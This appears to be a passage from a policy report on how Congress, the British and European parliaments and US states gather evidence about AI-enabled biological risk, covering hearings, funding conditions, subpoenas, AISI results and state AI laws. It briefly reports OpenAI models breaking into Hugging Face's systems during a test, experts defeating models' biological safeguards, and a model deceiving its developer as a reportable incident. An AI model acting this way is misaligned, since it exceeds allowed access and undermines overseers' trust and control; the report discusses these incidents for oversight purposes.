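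Letters are more useful when a follow-up such as a public hearing is due, because an agency that expects questions in public has a reason to prepare its answers. In September 2026 two chairmen on the House Science Committee wrote to the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation about biotechnology, including its convergence with AI. They asked each agency to identify significant gaps and emerging threats, and to say what extra powers or money it needed. One of the chairmen, Rich McCormick, chairs the investigations subcommittee, which scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and national security for 16 September, according to Legis1. But the chairmen did not write to CAISI or the Department of Homeland Security, which would know more about chatbots and attackers.

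Members also write to their own leaders, who decide what reaches the floor. Later that September, ten representatives from both parties urged Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to take up AI safety legislation immediately, but the House was about to leave for the elections, and Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. During a test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had not noticed for about a week. The representatives argued that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their argument applies equally to biological incidents.

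### The hearing of December 2025

On 17 December 2025 the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a public hearing on AI and biosecurity. Witnesses included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins and Matthew McKnight, who runs the biosecurity business of Ginkgo Bioworks. The database *Congressional Witnesses* also lists James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA, and Fiona Havers, formerly of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who appear to have been the other two. None of the four was a serving federal official.

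That limited what members could learn about the government's own knowledge. Representative Russ Fulcher asked which parts of Trump's order would stop biological threats, and what else Congress should do. Pannu, an academic, replied that the order invited Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Pannu added that the White House's OSTP had not yet released its policies defining dangerous research and that Congress "could ask for an update", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*.

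The written statement *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025) gave members useful information about a weakness in laboratory safety rules that the National Institutes of Health was then revising. The rules assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, so a safety expert can judge the work from the researcher's plan. An AI model that generates a design may draw on anything in its training data, and the rules need to say when a human expert must review the design.

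Diana Harshbarger, another member, asked whether there were early warning signs of AI-enabled misuse. McKnight described software that Ginkgo had developed with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to check a DNA sample for signs that someone had engineered the organism. Members thus learned of one capability the government had helped create, but from a company with an interest in selling such services.

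The hearing did not answer the most important questions, which were ones for officials. CAISI's director could have said which models the centre had tested for biology and whether any had raised concerns. An intelligence official could have said, at least in private, whether any hostile group was trying to use these models. Someone from OSTP could have explained why the research policy was already more than three months late.

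Committees can get officials to attend. A day later, the House Science Committee's investigations subcommittee held a hearing on research security with four officials from the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*. Members could ask the people responsible for the rules how they were applying them.

### Whether hearings are theatre

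Critics say public hearings let members perform but do little to inform anyone. The December hearing offers some evidence of this. Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, spoke mostly about measles, vaccines and health insurance (Clarke, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked why Republicans would examine "hypothetical future threats from AI" but not the measles outbreak (Pallone, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). The Republican majority's press release quoted exchanges with three members, all Republicans.

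The Democrats had a point, because a committee cannot judge the risk without looking at defences such as vaccines and disease surveillance. Clarke also complained that the majority had "simply refused" to ask the administration tough questions, and the witness list partly supports this. But neither statement raised the question of what the government knew about AI models, the most useful thing a hearing on this subject could have established.

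The hearing format makes serious questioning harder. Members usually have five minutes each, so a witness can talk until the time runs out, and the next member often changes the subject. Members also know that a short clip of a confrontation will reach more voters than a careful exchange about test design.

Defenders of hearings reply that preparing for one makes officials find out whether the work is late and agree on what to say about it, often for the first time. Testimony also creates a public record, so members can compare what an official said in March with what the agency has done by September. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime even if the witness is not under oath. Ban and Hill found that payment errors fell modestly after hearings, which suggests that the attention has some effect, though they studied a much easier problem.

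Anyone following the hearing could learn from Pannu's answer to Fulcher that the research policy was overdue, but OSTP took another seven months to release it. The answer was on the public record, but as an academic's remark it did not oblige any official to act. If Kratsios had promised to publish the policy by a particular date, members could at least have held him to that.

The critics are right about many hearings, but committees can do a lot to improve them. They can call the responsible official and send the main questions in advance, which makes "I will get back to you" a less acceptable answer. House rules also let a committee give its staff extra time to question a witness, which helps with a technical subject. Witnesses can give sensitive answers in a closed session the same afternoon. After the hearing, members can send written questions and publish the replies. None of this is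 expensive, though preparing well can take staff several weeks.

### Withholding money until a report arrives

Congress can pass a law that withholds part of an office's budget until the office delivers a report. Staff call this "fencing" the money. A typical clause limits the office to, say, 75 per cent of its travel funds until the secretary submits the report to named committees. Officials who spend the rest early risk breaking the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. Violators can be disciplined and, if the violation was deliberate, prosecuted.

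In the 2026 defence act, for example, Congress held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats, along with other material. Travel money is a good choice because losing it inconveniences senior officials without stopping the department's work.

Funding conditions can provoke constitutional disputes. In 2011 Congress barred OSTP from using its funds to deal with the Chinese government. The office's director met Chinese officials anyway, and the Justice Department advised that the ban interfered with the president's power over diplomacy. GAO concluded that OSTP had broken the law, although the sum was only about $3,500. Congress then cut the office's next budget by about a third. This condition banned an activity rather than withholding money until a report was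 delivered, but the episode shows how severely Congress can penalize a small White House office.

Congress can bar an agency from spending money until it delivers a report. But under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, it cannot give one committee the legal power to decide whether the report is good enough, because that would let a few members act with the force of law. An agency could therefore submit a vague report and still get the money. Congress can reduce this risk by listing in the law what the report must contain, such as the models tested, the dates and the evidence of uplift.

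Withholding CAISI's testing budget until CAISI reports on biological risk could prevent the tests the report needs. Congress would do better to withhold the Commerce Department's travel or front-office money, because the department's leaders can order the report and clear it for release.

A funding fence has to become law, so the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. That makes it a slow response to a missed deadline. It is a good precaution, though, because Congress can include it in the law that orders the report, before any deadline has been missed, when officials have less reason to treat it as an insult.

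### Subpoenas

#### What Congress may demand

The Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas. The leading case on them, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), arose when the Senate investigated the Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty, including its failure to prosecute wrongdoing in the Teapot Dome oil scandal. Daugherty's brother Mally, an Ohio banker, refused to appear, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest, reasoning that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information about the conditions it wants to change, and that people who have this information do not always volunteer it.

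A committee can use this power only for a legislative purpose, and its questions must relate to the subject the House or Senate has authorised it to investigate. It cannot conduct a criminal trial or expose someone's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A committee considering safeguards for AI models would easily meet these requirements if it asked a developer for its biological test results.

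Demands for a president's personal papers face a stricter test. In 2019 three House committees subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm and banks for his financial records. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected both Trump's argument that Congress needed to show a specific and demonstrated need and the House's argument that the ordinary test was enough. It told judges to consider:

- whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere
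- whether the subpoena is broader than it needs to be
- how well Congress has explained the way the papers would help it legislate
- how heavily the demand would burden the president

The parties settled in 2022, more than three years after the subpoenas. *Mazars* concerned personal papers, so it does not directly govern a demand for CAISI's test scores. Government lawyers might still argue that demands for White House documents, such as OSTP's drafts, deserve similar scrutiny. A committee can protect itself by naming the documents it wants, explaining which bill they bear on and recording its earlier attempts to get them.

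#### Executive privilege and bargaining

An administration that wants to refuse will often invoke executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain information from Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) but also held that a strong enough need can override it. The claim is strongest for advice to the president and for military or diplomatic secrets, weaker for an agency's internal discussions, and weaker still for plain facts. Congress would therefore find it hard to get a memo advising the president on whether to restrict a model, but much easier to get a table showing which models CAISI had tested and when.

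Most disputes end in a bargain, which lawyers call accommodation. The committee narrows its request, and the agency offers a briefing, a summary or a chance to read the documents without taking copies. Neither side wants to risk a court ruling that would weaken it in later disputes.

*United States v. AT&T* is unusually relevant to AI. In 1976 a House subcommittee, the forerunner of the one that held the December 2025 hearing, subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's requests for help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington did not rule fully for either the subcommittee or the Justice Department, and told them to negotiate. When they could not agree on everything, the court set out a compromise in which the subcommittee would get edited memoranda and its staff could check a sample against the originals.

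The same could happen if a committee subpoenaed a developer for the results of CAISI's tests on its models. The company would have at least some of the results and might welcome a legal order to hand them over. The administration could object that they were classified or dangerous to disclose. A sample check would suit this material well, because a biologist with a security clearance could confirm that a summary was accurate without the committee holding the test questions.

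#### When someone refuses

If bargaining fails, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold the person in contempt. The three ways to enforce a contempt finding all work better against companies than against officials.

| Method | How it works | Against a company | Against an official with the president's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The House or Senate votes to refer the case to a federal prosecutor; a conviction can mean a fine and up to a year in prison | A serious threat to the executives who refuse | The Justice Department has long declined to prosecute officials who follow a president's claim of privilege |
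| Civil lawsuit | The House or Senate asks a judge to order compliance | Available, though slow | The House can try, but the law is unsettled; the statute for Senate lawsuits excludes most such cases |
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate sends its own officer to detain the person | Lawful, but nobody has used it since the 1930s | The same, with a risk of confrontation between armed officers |

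Criminal contempt sometimes leads to prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump aides, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. But prosecutors brought those cases under President Biden, after both men had left government. A lawsuit against someone whom the White House supports can last longer than the committee's interest in the information. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021. After a delay that long, a test result for a frontier model would be largely out of date.

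AI companies have weaker grounds than officials for refusing Congress. They cannot claim executive privilege, and trade secrecy does not legally excuse them from answering, although committees often agree to protect trade secrets. Courts rarely let anyone sue to block a committee's subpoena in advance, so a company executive would normally have to comply or risk contempt. The publicity alone would give most companies a strong reason to reach an agreement with the committee.

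That makes subpoenas a better way to learn what developers know than what the government knows. A committee could obtain a company's unpublished uplift studies, its records of people defeating its biological safeguards and its correspondence with CAISI. It would still need officials for intelligence on hostile groups and for an overall judgement of the risk. A subpoena can compel people to testify and hand over existing documents, but not to carry out a test or write an assessment, so if CAISI has never tested a model for biology, the committee will learn only that no test was done.

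### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, while Trump remains president. They will choose the subjects and most of the witnesses for hearings, and their chairs will control subpoenas. They will also be able to write the Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight plan. At the start of the last Congress, Democrats on the committee offered 23 amendments to the plan that were aimed at the health department, and Republicans rejected them as unnecessary, according to Clarke, a Democrat.

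Democrats might not use this power on AI and biology. They have spent two years waiting to question Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, about vaccines and staff cuts, and those hearings will compete with any on AI for staff and time. The subjects overlap, so a hearing on pandemic preparedness could include an hour on whether the health department has planned for an AI-assisted attack. That would address Pallone's complaint that Congress was neglecting present dangers for future ones.

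The administration will also have less reason to cooperate. In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", FedScoop reported, and his Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute any official Congress holds in contempt. The administration is likely to delay requests that look partisan, so Democratic chairs would be wise to send letters jointly with Republicans such as Banks, whom it has more reason to answer.

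Some work already under way will need a new sponsor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September into the Hugging Face breach and the wider risks of AI. From January he will be in the minority and will need Democratic support to issue a subpoena. He may well get it, since he wrote S. 2938, the bill for compulsory testing, with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a new chair has to issue them again. Senate subpoenas do not lapse in this way, because the Senate treats itself as a continuing body.

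A party that controls the Senate can also refuse to move a nominee forward until the department answers its questions, and it needs no new law to do so. The tactic works only if there is a nominee the White House wants, and it leaves a post empty, which would be self-defeating if the job was to run biosecurity. Funding conditions remain possible too, because Trump will want a defence bill and spending bills even from a Democratic Congress. He could veto a bill over such a condition, but he would be giving up legislation he wants to keep a report on biology from a committee.

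The new chairs could start with OSTP's July policy, which commits the office to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A committee could write to Kratsios in January to ask who is in the group, how often it meets and what it has concluded about current models. If he has not answered by March, the committee could call him to a hearing and, at the same time, subpoena the developers for their own test results. It would then have some evidence by the summer, when Congress is drafting the next defence bill and can make funding conditional on receiving whatever is still missing.

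## Other legislatures: Britain, the European Union and US states

Congress has to write letters, withhold money and issue subpoenas because the president's officials belong to a separate branch of government. British ministers sit in Parliament and have to answer questions there. The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission, the EU's executive, but has little control over its daily work. US state legislatures can impose duties on AI companies, but have no national laboratories or intelligence agencies to consult.

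### How the British Parliament asks

Any member of either house of the UK Parliament can put a written question to the government without a vote or a chair's permission. Parliament publishes the question and answer online, usually within a few weeks. Ministers can decline to answer if finding the information would cost too much or publishing it would harm national security.

On 2 January 2026, a member asked the science department whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities in frontier AI models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied 12 days later that the department did not set thresholds for risks that other departments managed (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). He listed the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, but did not say whether any of them had set a threshold.

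A second question was what the government could do to delay or ban a model if its own testers found a serious risk that it would help users develop CBRN weapons. Narayan mentioned existing legislation on chemical and biological incidents and a procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. He named no power to stop a release, so there is probably none designed for the purpose, though he did not say so.

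A minister can easily answer a written question narrowly, and the member then has to ask again. Here the obvious next step was to put the first question to all four departments. By September, Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister and had a post in the Cabinet Office, one of the four. He would now find it harder to refer the question elsewhere.

Select committees, which examine the work of departments, can question a minister for an hour or more. The House of Commons gives them the power to send for "persons, papers and records". They can summon private citizens and company executives, but not members of either house. Nearly all ministers are members, but they almost always come when invited. Civil servants also attend, but they speak for their ministers, so a government scientist may not feel free to criticise policy.

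The power over companies is real but hard to enforce. In 2018 a Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that he had obtained in a lawsuit. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused the same committee's invitations and stayed outside its jurisdiction. Dominic Cummings, a political campaigner, also refused to appear that year, and the Commons only formally reprimanded him. A committee would have a better chance of enforcing its demands on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than on a developer whose executives and records are in California.

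A committee generally needs a vote of the whole House to force the government to release papers. In December 2018 MPs found the government, which had no majority of its own, in contempt for withholding its legal advice on Brexit, and ministers published the advice the next day. A government with a secure majority would rarely lose such a vote, so British committees rely more on publicity than on compulsion.

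Committees can also request assessments by letter. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what assessment the government had made of the Hugging Face breach, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she gave him two weeks to reply and warned that the committee intended to publish his answer. She did not ask about biology, but a similar request of four or five lines could ask for a list of the models that the government had tested for biological risk.

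#### Research and secrets

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives both houses short, impartial briefings on scientific subjects, which outside experts review before publication. Like the Congressional Research Service, it explains the evidence without recommending a policy. It has no right to a company's test results or to secret intelligence, so it can only help members understand published findings.

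Secret material goes to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine MPs and peers that oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some other intelligence bodies. The prime minister nominates its members and Parliament appoints them. The committee can require the agencies to provide information, though a minister can veto disclosure in some cases. It is therefore the natural place to ask whether a hostile group is trying to use AI to make a biological weapon.

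Other members see only what the committee publishes. The prime minister receives each report first and can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The prime minister also influences when reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

### What Parliament has learned about biology

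The government's main source is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, with their developers' cooperation. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to Onwurah that the institute's new name reflected a focus on serious security risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons.

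For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from more than 30 systems. The report is the most detailed official evidence on AI and biology that Parliament has received in public.

| What the institute measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
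| Answers to more than 280 open-ended biology questions | Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38 per cent | The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the experts |
| Advice on solving problems in biology experiments | Experts scored 44 per cent | The best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts |
| Non-experts' written protocols for a virology procedure | Non-experts with only the internet | With AI, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
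| Time an expert needed to defeat a model's biological safeguards | Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes for the earlier model, more than 7 hours for the later one |

The percentage increases are relative, so a score 60 per cent higher than 38 per cent is about 61 per cent, and one almost 90 per cent higher than 44 per cent is a little over 80 per cent. The protocol result is an odds ratio, so readers cannot tell from it how many people in either group succeeded. It is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices on computer-based biology tasks. Two separate studies suggest that AI greatly helps untrained people with the written part of the work.

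The evidence on laboratory work is weaker. The AI Security Institute reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the institute gives no numbers and no success rate for people without AI. More motivated or able participants may have used the model more, so the link between use and success does not show how much the model helped. The Active Site trial, which had a proper comparison group, found no clear effect on completing its core tasks.

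The institute chose not to compare named models, and it withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is a sensible way to handle an information hazard, and it shows that a government can publish useful biological results without helping attackers. But although the institute found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, an MP cannot tell from the report which company's model had the weakest safeguards.

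The report also covers capabilities and uplift, not who might attack. For information on possible attackers, Parliament has the government's yearly progress report on its biosecurity strategy. The July 2026 edition, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), warns that hostile states and other groups remain interested in using biological material, and that new technology is making the skills for high-risk research easier to get. It gives no probability for either warning and does not name the groups, so members still have no public risk assessment to debate.

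The UK Government also promised to publish a second trends report on biology within a year, and to "scope options to legislate" on AI-enabled biological risks. The second promise is weak, because officials could meet it just by listing options. Keir Starmer's government made both promises and has since left office, so a committee would do well to ask the current government whether it will keep them.

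Parliament also draws on outside experts and the institute's publications. In a session on engineering biology, outside experts told a committee that some new capabilities could cause serious harm and might need more oversight, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In a House of Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer relayed a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei about biological weapons, then quoted the institute's report on the danger of losing control of AI systems.

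The institute can do this work only while companies cooperate. In October 2025 a peer asked whether ministers would give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government by stressing its commitment to research. Parliament has not required the institute by law to publish, so a future minister could quietly end the series of reports. A short law requiring it to publish twice a year would prevent that.

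### How the European Parliament asks

The EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer written questions from members of the European Parliament. Each member can ask up to 20 in three months. The Commission has six weeks to reply, or three weeks for a priority question. Committees can also call commissioners and officials to hearings, and Parliament can set up a temporary committee of inquiry. But Parliament has no equivalent of the congressional subpoena, under which an executive who refuses to comply can face prison.

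The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings for members, and a panel of members commissions longer studies of science and technology from outside experts. Both work mainly from public sources, and neither can demand a developer's biological test results.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that refuses. These powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or its British counterpart.

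Little of this evidence has to reach Parliament. As adopted, the Act requires the Commission to report to it on how well the AI Office is working by August 2028, and on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must also review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. None of these duties requires it to tell Parliament what a developer found when testing a model for biological risk. The Act also protects trade secrets and other confidential information that officials collect.

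A member therefore has to ask, and a written question would work best if the Commission could answer it without disclosing secrets. The Commission could say how many developers had submitted biological risk assessments, how many it had challenged and whether it had run any tests of its own. It would struggle to argue that this information would help an attacker.

### Whether the AI Act covers biological models

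Members would learn nothing about models outside the Act's strictest rules from such a question. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined whether the rules apply to ESM3, a family of models that predict and design proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The developer keeps the two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, on its own computers and filters requests for safety.

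A model must meet two conditions before the Act's strictest duties apply, and ESM3 may not meet the first. The model must be "general-purpose", which means that it shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. One explanatory passage suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. Another gives only text, audio, images and video as examples.

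The Commission's guidelines suggest a narrower definition, in which a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, not human language. The guidelines also exclude models trained only to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems, which are similarly specialised. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

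At the second stage, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. ESM3 used fewer, but the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on its capabilities. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the legislators evidently had models that handle them in mind. However, the Commission can designate only a model that has already passed the first stage.

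Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Their case has a factual weakness. They say that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but that is the developer's figure for the largest version. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training data and then by six:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

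On this estimate, the version that anyone can download is well below even the 10²³ mark. To cover it, the Commission would have to delete the language requirement from the guidelines and also consider what the model can do, not only computing power.

Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines. It could do either without outside approval, and they favour doing both. Parliament and the member states could instead amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous biological model directly, which would be the clearest solution but also the slowest. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though this would not address misuse inside the EU.

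The case for coverage depends on how much such models help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on the model's documentation and did not test the model. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. Heavy duties could also fall on academic groups with no compliance staff. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short risk assessment from the developers of the most capable biological models and impose further duties only if that assessment showed a serious problem. Without a requirement of this kind, the AI Office may have no information about these models to give a member who asks.

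### What California tells its legislators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about a hundredth of the law's computing threshold.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form.

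Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and dangerous details but must describe what they removed and why. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This rule is well suited to changes like the one Anthropic made to its threshold for novel weapons in 2026.

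The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two further kinds of information through what Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as a confidential portal:

- summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, normally every three months
- reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery

Neither is designed to capture biological uplift. If a developer finds that a model it sells gives novices substantial help, the state is entitled only to the summary published for everyone. Incidents generally have to be reported only if they cause actual harm or involve a model deceiving its developer. The breach of biological safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would probably not have been reportable, because Anthropic did not allege that anyone was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California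 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tougher regulation want a lower threshold.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report that combines incident details and removes names. The office may also pass on individual incident reports after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The state technology department must advise legislators each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Legislators could use that advice to ask whether the 10²⁶ threshold should apply to biological models.

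Like the one in H.R. 1736, the incident report could be nearly empty even if models have become much more dangerous.

California may soon collect more information. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent assessment of AI systems and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November he recommended making independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment, and widening incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If legislators write these recommendations into law, they could also require a yearly summary of the biological results for the legislature.

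### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York will require large developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and issue yearly reports. But New York does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An employee who thinks a company has played down a biological result is therefore safer reporting it in California or Illinois.

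Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

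The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. Unlike the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Those officials can ask to see the auditor's report, but the company can still redact it. The law gives the state no clear right to an unredacted copy. Its drafters apparently thought the state might sometimes obtain one, because the law exempts any unredacted copy those officials hold from freedom of information requests. The auditor may therefore know more about a company's biological testing than the state does.

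Illinois legislators will get their first yearly report from the emergency agency by 1 January 2029. It will contain anonymised information about incidents, recommended changes to the law and anything else the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The last category gives Illinois an advantage over California, because it lets the agency include a plain account of what the audits and company reports show about biological risk. A committee chair could request that account by letter now, while the agency is still designing the report.

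### Who sees the evidence

| Legislature | Where the evidence starts | Who can see the fullest version | What legislators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliament | Government tests, with companies' cooperation | The AI Security Institute, parts of government and the company concerned | Combined results without model names; ministers' answers |
| European Parliament | Developers' assessments and incident reports | The developer and, if it demands the material, the Commission | General reports on how the Act is working; answers to questions |
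| California | Developers' assessments and incident reports | The developer; emergency officials see confidential summaries | Public summaries; yearly anonymised incident reports |
| New York | Developers' assessments and incident reports | The developer; state officials see incident reports | Public summaries; yearly reports from the new office |
| Illinois | Developers' assessments and incident reports, with independent audits | The developer and its auditor | Public summaries; redacted audits; a yearly report from 2029 |

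Ordinary members of these legislatures have no automatic right to unredacted biological test results. But Illinois's auditors will be able to compare a company's redacted publications with the full versions and judge whether the company removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

Congress could learn most from Britain about what to publish and from the EU about how to get the evidence. The British report gives designs, scores and error ranges in language legislators can follow, but the institute needs companies' permission to test their models. The Commission does not need permission, but it has no duty to publish anything comparable. A US law could give CAISI the Commission's right of access and require it to publish a report like the British one.

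The state laws may not last long enough for anyone to judge how well they work. If the next Congress revived the House package that would override some of them, and the override covered SB 315, Illinois could lose its audits before the first auditor reports.
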